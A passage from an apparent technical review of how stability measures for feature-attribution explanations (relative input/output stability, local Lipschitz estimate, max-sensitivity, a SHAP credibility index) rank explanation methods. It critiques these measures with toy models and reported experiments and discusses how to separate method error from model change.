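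The ripple model still scores poorly when we average over many similar inputs. If each feature can change by up to 0.1 and all points count equally, no point exceeds the tolerance, so OSR equals the average sensitivity from the second section, 1.05. The strictest filter keeps only inputs with exactly the same output. There is one such input for each value of x2, and if we weight those values equally, the average is still 1.05. The filter doesn't lower the average because it only limits changes in the output, and the ripple's gradient doesn't depend on the output.

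A theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues explains why. Let n(x) be the gradient rescaled to length 1. For two points x and x′ on the same surface of equal output, and under mild conditions, they show that

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ λ·s,

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface in the region and s is the length of the shortest path between the points along the surface. In the ripple model the surface has a maximum curvature of 100. The path between the two points is about 0.038 long, so the limit is 3.8, and the actual change is 1.41. The right-hand side doesn't contain the output, which is the same at both points anyway. At equal outputs, only the curvature of the surface and the length of the path limit how far the gradient can turn.

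Extending the condition to all the model's outputs would not solve the problem either, because the dog-and-cat attack kept the whole output vector nearly constant. *Rethinking Robustness* presents its measure as a way to tell wrong explanations from accurate explanations of poorly trained models. Its filter can do this when poor training shows in the model's output, but not when the model's function is curved and its output barely changes.

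### What a constant ranking shows

The correct order of the methods can depend on the model, although Kiourti and colleagues treat the constant order in their experiment as evidence that OSR measures the methods and not the model. On the quadratic pair with c = 1, the gradient changes by 0.01 and the Shapley value with a baseline of zero changes by 0.01005, so the gradient is slightly more stable. On the ripple pair, the gradient changes by 2 and the Shapley values stay at (1, 0). OSR therefore ranks the two methods in opposite orders on the two pairs, even though both explanations are exact for both models. The constant order in the experiment is a result for the networks and methods tested, and the definition of OSR does not guarantee it for others.

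The scale of the attributions could also produce the same ranking of methods across models. If a method's attribution vectors have length 0.01, reversing every sign between two inputs moves them by only 0.02, whereas a 1% change in the length of a vector of length 10 moves it by 0.1. If lengths differ this much between methods, the method with the shortest vectors will rank first for almost any model. Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the sensitivity measure, as the paper defines it, also uses raw distances and its rankings did change. Repeating the comparison with attributions rescaled to length 1 would show how much scale contributes.

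A related benchmark suggests that methods can rank in the same order across datasets without a limit on the logits. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compares explanations before and after input changes such as a 15-degree rotation or added noise, and keeps only pairs with the same predicted class. It scores each pair by the spatial similarity of the two heatmaps, the correlation of their rankings and the overlap of their top 100 values. None of these scores depends on the overall scale of the attributions. On all three datasets, Grad-CAM ranked first, followed by Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME.

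Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from a late layer, often on a 7 by 7 grid, and enlarges it to the size of the image. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this coarse grid absorbs small changes. If so, a method could stay at the top of a stability ranking because of its low resolution, regardless of what the model does. They compare across datasets rather than between good and bad models, so their results don't directly contradict the claim for OSR. Showing that the filter is responsible would require computing the same distances on the same kind of generated images with and without the limit on the logits.

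They also consider a stricter condition that would exclude pairs where the model's confidence changes by more than a threshold, but leave its effect as an open question. This condition would resemble the OSR filter, with probabilities instead of logits, and would admit the ripple pair for the same reason.

Their results show how much a filter can remove. On average, only 34.5% of images kept their predicted class after added noise, and 0.1% after a shift of 20 pixels. These rates partly reflect the models, which the authors did not retrain for two of the datasets. For one of those datasets, they replaced the final layer with a new one that they apparently never trained. The reported rates are also inconsistent. The highest rates listed for the five kinds of change average about 41%, so no dataset could average more than that, yet the average given for ImageNet is 63.3%.

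Other researchers have changed how a measure compares attributions rather than which inputs it compares. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that common measures penalise harmless shifts of a pixel or two. In one photograph of a flower, only 14% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 after an attack. Counting a pixel as preserved if it lies within two pixels of one in the other set raises the figure to 40% or 62%, depending on which set's pixels are counted. On two datasets of small images, allowing a shift of one pixel raised the average from near 40% to above 90%.

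This correction is reasonable when nobody would read the two heatmaps differently, but it applies equally to faithful and unfaithful explanations. When an explanation shifts to a neighbouring pixel, Kamath and colleagues reduce the penalty by the same amount whether the model has started to rely on that pixel, which makes the shift correct, or has not changed, which makes it a mistake.

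## How the measures rank explanation methods in experiments

The 2022 paper that introduced the three relative measures also tested them, and researchers have since applied them and the local Lipschitz estimate to image classifiers, tree ensembles and models of human movement. Most of these experiments rank explanation methods on models whose correct explanations are unknown, so the rankings show which method's explanations changed least but not whether they should have changed.

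### The 2022 comparison of seven methods

Agarwal and colleagues used three tabular datasets and trained two models on each, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. German Credit describes 1,000 bank clients, whom the models classify as good or bad credit risks. Their version of COMPAS has 18,876 defendants, whom the models classify as bail or no bail. Adult has 48,842 people, and the models predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year.

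The experiment compared the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigns attributions at random. For each dataset and model, it used 100 test points and 50 perturbations of each, so every method produced 5,100 explanations. The 233% gap between the upper bound on RIS and the measured values, discussed earlier, comes from the same experiment.

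On the neural networks, SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations under relative representation stability (RRS) and relative output stability (ROS), outperforming the other methods by 12.7% on average. The paper doesn't make this claim for relative input stability (RIS). The size of the lead is unclear because the paper doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to the scores or to their logarithms, which the figures show. A 12.7% lead in the scores would be modest. But if the percentage refers to natural logarithms and those of the other methods average 5, for example, SmoothGrad's logarithm is about 4.4 and its score is 47% lower.

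SmoothGrad's lead under both RRS and ROS is weaker confirmation than it seems. RIS, RRS and ROS share a numerator, and their denominators don't depend on the explanation method, so all three rank the methods in the same order for any one pair of inputs. Their overall rankings can differ only because the maximum may fall on a different neighbour, or because the measures weight inputs differently when scores are summarised.

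The median RIS was below the median RRS and ROS for every method. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the strong influence of input differences on RIS, and they conclude that RRS and ROS better capture the stability of the underlying model. But the three measures share a numerator and have different denominators, so the result mostly shows that the relative change in the inputs was larger than the relative change in the hidden activations and numerically larger than the absolute change in the logits. It doesn't show that RRS and ROS are stricter, since rescaling the logits could push ROS below RIS.

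Agarwal and colleagues did not report a faithfulness score beside the rankings. This matters most for the top-ranked method, because averaging gradients over a region makes an explanation steadier even where the model's gradient changes. Myana and colleagues measured both stability and faithfulness when they tested their variant of Integrated Gradients on six ImageNet classifiers. One of their faithfulness tests starts with a blurred image, restores pixels in order of attribution and tracks the classifier's accuracy. On ResNet101, plain Integrated Gradients had the worst max-sensitivity of six methods but the best result on this test. SmoothGrad was third for max-sensitivity and last on the test. The new variant was the most stable method and came second on the test, so there was no simple trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

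### Agreement between the measures

Myana and colleagues computed max-sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate and RIS for the same explanations. They perturbed each of 100 images 50 times, changing every pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.1. Besides their own method and SmoothGrad, they tested Integrated Gradients and three earlier variants of it. Blur IG uses progressively blurred images as its path, Guided IG steers the path away from large gradients, and IDGI weights each feature by its squared gradient. The table shows the results for ResNet101, where lower values mean more stable explanations.

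| Method | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularised variant | 0.000086 | 0.0000038 | 1.07 |
| IDGI | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 0.0062 | 102 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 0.0078 | 12.5 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 0.0166 | 88.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 0.0307 | 30.3 |

Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate give identical rankings because of how the neighbours were sampled. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the total distance is almost always close to √(150,528 × 0.01/3), or 22.4. Dividing the max-sensitivities in the table by 22.4 gives the Lipschitz scores, apart from rounding. The Lipschitz estimate is meant to detect abrupt changes over short distances, but none of the sampled neighbours is near the original image, so in this experiment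 it adds no information to max-sensitivity.

Under RIS, SmoothGrad falls from third to last, and Integrated Gradients rises from last to fourth. Myana and colleagues use the normwise formula without a floor, so RIS differs from the Lipschitz ratio only through the lengths of the input and the explanation. Every method explains the same images, so the different order must come from the lengths of the explanations. The averages suggest that Integrated Gradients' explanations were about 17 times as long as SmoothGrad's, though a few extreme images could distort this estimate.

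A change to a method can even make it more stable by one measure and less stable by another. Myana and colleagues also averaged Integrated Gradients over ten noisy copies of each image, with fewer steps per copy to keep the total computation the same. On ResNet101, this reduced max-sensitivity from 0.687 to 0.280 but raised RIS from 30 to 141.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared 14 measures on a larger set of nine real methods and three dummies, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR10. To compare two measures, they calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rank all the methods in the same order and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

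On ImageNet, τ between max-sensitivity and average sensitivity was 0.91 for one network and 1.0 for another. The 12 methods form 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.91 means that the two measures ordered only three pairs of methods differently. Stassin and colleagues regard measures with a τ above 0.9 as potentially redundant. Only one other pair of measures exceeded 0.9, and neither pair included the local Lipschitz estimate. The settings for max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate probably differed, for example in the type of noise or the scaling of attributions, because the two measures should agree almost perfectly on large images with the same random perturbations.

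They also found no significant correlation between measures from different families, such as robustness and faithfulness, on either ImageNet network. A method's stability rank was therefore a poor guide to its faithfulness rank. However, with only 12 methods and a correction for multiple tests, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation.

Measures of properties other than stability also disagree. In an example from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023), the gradient ranks first or last of three methods depending on which faithfulness measure is used. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark with 17 explanation methods, 20 measures and 378,000 scores. According to Elangovan and Ting's summary, its metrics conflict and produce unreliable rankings. Schiller and colleagues conclude from their tests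 of uncertainty attributions that no single metric is enough.

### A credibility index and the Lipschitz score

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a stability measure for business users, who mostly care about the main reasons for a prediction. Their credibility index is

CIES(x) = max(0, 1 − D / M).

D is the weighted sum of the absolute changes in the features' attributions, averaged over the neighbours. M is the weighted sum of the absolute attributions at x, with the same weights. The weights are proportional to 1 for the feature with the largest attribution, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the next and so on, and they add up to 1. If an explanation goes from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.35), the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, D is 0.083, M is 0.5 and the index is 0.83, compared with 1 for a perfectly stable explanation.

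They tested the index on three datasets: one on customers who leave a telecoms company, one on employees who resign, and German Credit. The models were a random forest and three kinds of gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. They trained each model once on the original data and once on data balanced with SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rarer class. For each of 100 test cases per model, they generated 20 neighbours with noise of 3% of each numerical feature's value and computed exact SHAP values.

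The table gives averages over all datasets. Văduva and colleagues convert the local Lipschitz estimate L into the score 1/(1 + L), so that higher values are better.

| Model | Credibility index | Index with equal weights | Lipschitz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.307 |
| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.144 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.766 | 0.159 |

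Both measures rank the random forest first and CatBoost second, and the rankings differ only in the order of LightGBM and XGBoost. However, CatBoost does almost as well as the random forest on the credibility index but much worse on the Lipschitz score.

Văduva and colleagues argue that the boosted models have a few unimportant features whose volatile attributions affect the Lipschitz ratio but hardly change the index. This can explain only a small part of the gap, because giving all features equal weight lowers CatBoost's index only from 0.924 to 0.892, still far above 0.307.

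Scale is a more likely cause, because the index divides by the size of the explanation and the Lipschitz ratio does not. By default, the usual software for exact SHAP values on trees explains a random forest's probability but a boosted model's log-odds, which can be much larger numbers. If the experiments used this default, the Lipschitz score favours the random forest partly because of the units.

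### Random attributions and other dummies

*From Movements to Metrics* tested the measures by including random attributions, which are certainly wrong, alongside those from two closely related methods, CAM and Grad-CAM. The attributions were for a network that recognises 60 kinds of action from the positions of body joints. To create the neighbours, the researchers moved each joint a fixed distance in a random direction and kept the same shift in every frame of the recording. They used distances from 2.5 to 80 centimetres, while the sensor that recorded the joints has an error of 1 to 7 centimetres.

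The experiments covered the network's best class, "jump up", where it classified 275 of 276 recordings correctly, and its worst, "writing", where it classified 174 of 272 correctly. In both classes, RIS, RRS and ROS rated random attributions as less stable than CAM and Grad-CAM at every distance. A faithfulness measure, which moves the joints with the highest attributions and records how much the prediction changes, did much worse. For "writing", it rated random attributions above CAM and Grad-CAM at every distance except 80 centimetres. The paper concludes that stability is the more dependable metric when perturbations are small.

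However, rejecting random attributions is an easy test for a stability measure, since drawing new attributions for every input guarantees large changes. If the attributions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the distance between two draws is typically about 71% of the length of one of them when there are many features. An explanation method ranks above random attributions if its explanations change less than this.

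Some correct explanations would fail this comparison. The ripple model's exact gradient changes by 141% normwise between (1, 0.2π) and (1, 0.21π), so for this pair of points, a measure that uses normwise changes would usually rate it less stable than random attributions.

Dummy explanations that don't change with the input are harder to reject. Stassin and colleagues used three dummies that ignore the classifier: a random map, a Sobel filter, which detects edges in the image, and a fixed bell-shaped map that peaks in the centre. The bell-shaped map, like any constant explanation, is perfectly stable. The Sobel filter applies the same weights to every image, which limits how fast its output can change as the image changes. Even random attributions become perfectly stable if the software draws them once and reuses them for every input.

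Hedström and colleagues developed a more general test, MetaQuantus, which examines how a measure's scores respond to changes in the input or the model. The scores should stay similar after a minor change that leaves the prediction the same, and change clearly after a disruptive one, such as randomising the model's weights. The researchers acknowledge that MetaQuantus tests whether a measure is reliable, not whether it captures the intended quality, because the correct explanations are usually unknown.

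A measure that detects only errors in the explanation could fail the second part of this test even if it works correctly. If we replace a model's weights with random ones and recompute the exact gradient, the explanation is still exact, so the measure should give the same score as before. The local Lipschitz estimate could pass because randomising the weights changes the model's curvature. A good result on MetaQuantus therefore doesn't show that a measure can distinguish an erratic method from an erratic model.

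### Changing the noise, the model or the floor

Rankings have held up reasonably well when researchers changed the noise level, both in the skeleton study and on the telecoms data, where Văduva and colleagues tried noise of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. The random forest's index fell from 0.979 at 1% noise to 0.920 at 10%, and LightGBM's from 0.882 to 0.761, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

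Changing the explanation method can reverse the models' stability ranking. On the original telecoms data, CatBoost is the most stable boosted model with SHAP, followed by LightGBM and XGBoost. LIME gives the opposite order, although its scores are close (0.800, 0.810 and 0.812). The random forest was the most stable model with LIME on all three datasets.

Elangovan and Ting found a larger reversal on chest X-rays. They trained three image classifiers in two stages and compared the explanations after epoch 8, during the first stage, with those after epoch 19, near the end of training. They kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three classifiers labeled correctly at both epochs. For each image, they marked the areas with high attributions in each explanation and divided the area marked in both by the area marked in either.

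| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. The paper describes this as a complete reversal, though ResNet50V2 is last with both methods. The X-rays stayed the same between the two measurements, but training updated the networks' weights. The overlap between the explanations therefore depends on both how each network changed and how each method displays that change, so a perfect overlap would not necessarily be correct.

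In the results of Myana and colleagues, the ranking of explanation methods varies less between networks under max-sensitivity than under RIS. Under max-sensitivity, the order of the six methods is the same on five of the six networks, and on the other only SmoothGrad and Blur IG swap places. Under RIS, their own method and Blur IG are always first and second, but SmoothGrad ranges from third to last. The greater consistency of max-sensitivity is not necessarily an advantage because, as with the experiment on well and badly trained models, consistent differences in the length of the attributions could produce the same order on almost any network.

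A different floor can also reverse a ranking. Suppose we use ROS to compare two methods at the same two neighbours, P and Q. The output changes by 0.0001 at P and by 0.1 at Q. Method A's explanation changes by 2% at P and 100% at Q, while method B's changes by 5% at P and 50% at Q. With a floor of 0.000001, A scores 200 and B scores 500, so A looks more stable. With a floor of 0.01, A scores 10 and B scores 5.

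Such small denominators occurred in the skeleton study, which redefined ROS to use the percent change in the predicted probability. Some scores were on the order of ten million, which the researchers traced to the probability hardly changing even after large perturbations. The floor may also have determined some of the RIS scores. The study computed RIS separately for joint velocities, which are a separate input to the network. If these velocities are differences between frames, a shift that is the same in every frame cancels out and the denominator falls to its floor.

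### Computing cost

All of these measures require a new explanation for every neighbour, so their running time depends mainly on the explanation method. Myana and colleagues count a million forward and backward passes through the network for Integrated Gradients and its variants, with 200 steps, 100 images and 50 perturbations per image. At the average times they measured for ResNet101 on an Nvidia A100 graphics card, a million steps would take about 26 minutes for Integrated Gradients and nearly nine hours for Guided IG, which can't compute its steps in parallel.

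Stassin and colleagues limited the robustness measures to ten perturbations per image to save time. Even so, computing average sensitivity for one method, Poly-CAM, took about 22 hours with five parallel jobs on an older graphics card. Using 50 perturbations would take more than four days if the time grows in proportion to the number of explanations. Exact SHAP values for trees are much faster to compute, and Văduva and colleagues report 0.01 to 0.10 seconds per case for their index.

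Myana and colleagues suggest estimating the noise in a single attribution map, which takes little compute, as a substitute for measuring stability. One version applies a small filter that removes smooth patterns, calculates the variance of what remains and takes the negative logarithm to base 10, so a higher score means less noise. The score needs no perturbed inputs, but it depends on the scale of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 raises it by 6, which is close to the 6.7 by which their method led the next best on ResNet101. A uniform map would have no noise, and they warn that low noise and high stability don't guarantee faithfulness.

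### Separating method error from model change

Researchers have attributed poor stability scores to either the explanation method or the model. *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (2022) interprets a Lipschitz constant that rises with image noise as an error in the explanation method. Yet it also expects noise to make the classifier rely on other elements in the image, in which case a faithful explanation should change. *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of survival over time, reports a log RIS of 3.49 on one dataset and suggests that the model may be responsible, because it may have overfitted the sparse data, so that any perturbation may drastically change its predictions. The score alone cannot confirm either interpretation.

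Some researchers therefore compare the explanation's stability with the output's. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses the Lipschitz criterion alongside Local Surrogate Stability, which gives better scores to methods whose explanations vary only when the model's output does. The ripple model's exact gradient would score badly on that measure, as it does on ROS.

Văduva and colleagues correlated their index with the stability of the predicted probability. Squaring the rank correlations suggests that the two share about 52% of their variance for the random forest, but only 11% to 20% for the boosted models. They conclude that for boosted models the index mostly measures something specific to the explanation.

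But the SHAP values in this experiment were exact. If an explanation should give the Shapley values, there was no method error to detect, and all the variation in the index came from the models and the inputs. The variation that prediction stability doesn't account for would then be real changes in how the model's output divides among the features, which the probability alone doesn't show. The model's effect can be large. On the employee data, balancing the training data with SMOTE lowered LightGBM's average index from 0.936 to 0.700, although accuracy rose slightly and the explanations were exact both times.

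This experiment varies the model while the explanations stay exact. To separate method error from model change, researchers would also need to add errors of known size to the explanations and vary those errors independently of the model's curvature. They would need models whose true attributions they can calculate. Datasets with annotated explanations are not enough. Myana and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic images built from labelled bird parts, but its labels mark the parts that are sufficient to identify a species, which may differ from the parts a particular network uses. Hedström and colleagues make the more general point that true explanations require perfect knowledge of the model.

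A small version of the design uses f(x1, x2) = x1 + sin(ω·x2)/ω, which is the ripple model when ω is 100. Its gradient is (1, cos(ω·x2)), so raising ω increases the curvature without making the model steeper. The table compares the exact gradient with two wrong explanations, one that doubles the gradient's second entry and one that always gives (1, 0). The starting point is (1, 0.2π), each feature can change by up to 0.1, and RIS uses elementwise division, with 0/0 counted as no change.

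| Explanation | Lipschitz, ω = 10 | Lipschitz, ω = 100 | RIS, ω = 10 | RIS, ω = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 4.6 | 72 | 2.9 | 46 |
| Second entry doubled | 9.2 | 145 | 2.9 | 46 |
| Always (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A measure of method error would give the exact gradient the same score for both values of ω and give both wrong explanations worse scores. Doubling the gradient changes the local Lipschitz estimate, but the model's curvature affects it far more. Doubling doesn't change RIS, and both measures give the constant explanation a better score than the correct one.

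In a larger experiment, each method would need its own target, such as the gradient for a saliency map or the best linear fit over a stated range for LIME. Methods that sample randomly would also need repeated runs on the same input, as in the work of Conti and colleagues, to measure their noise separately. The experiment could use real networks, because software can calculate their exact gradients at any input. The low-curvature training described in the first section could vary their curvature while keeping accuracy almost constant.
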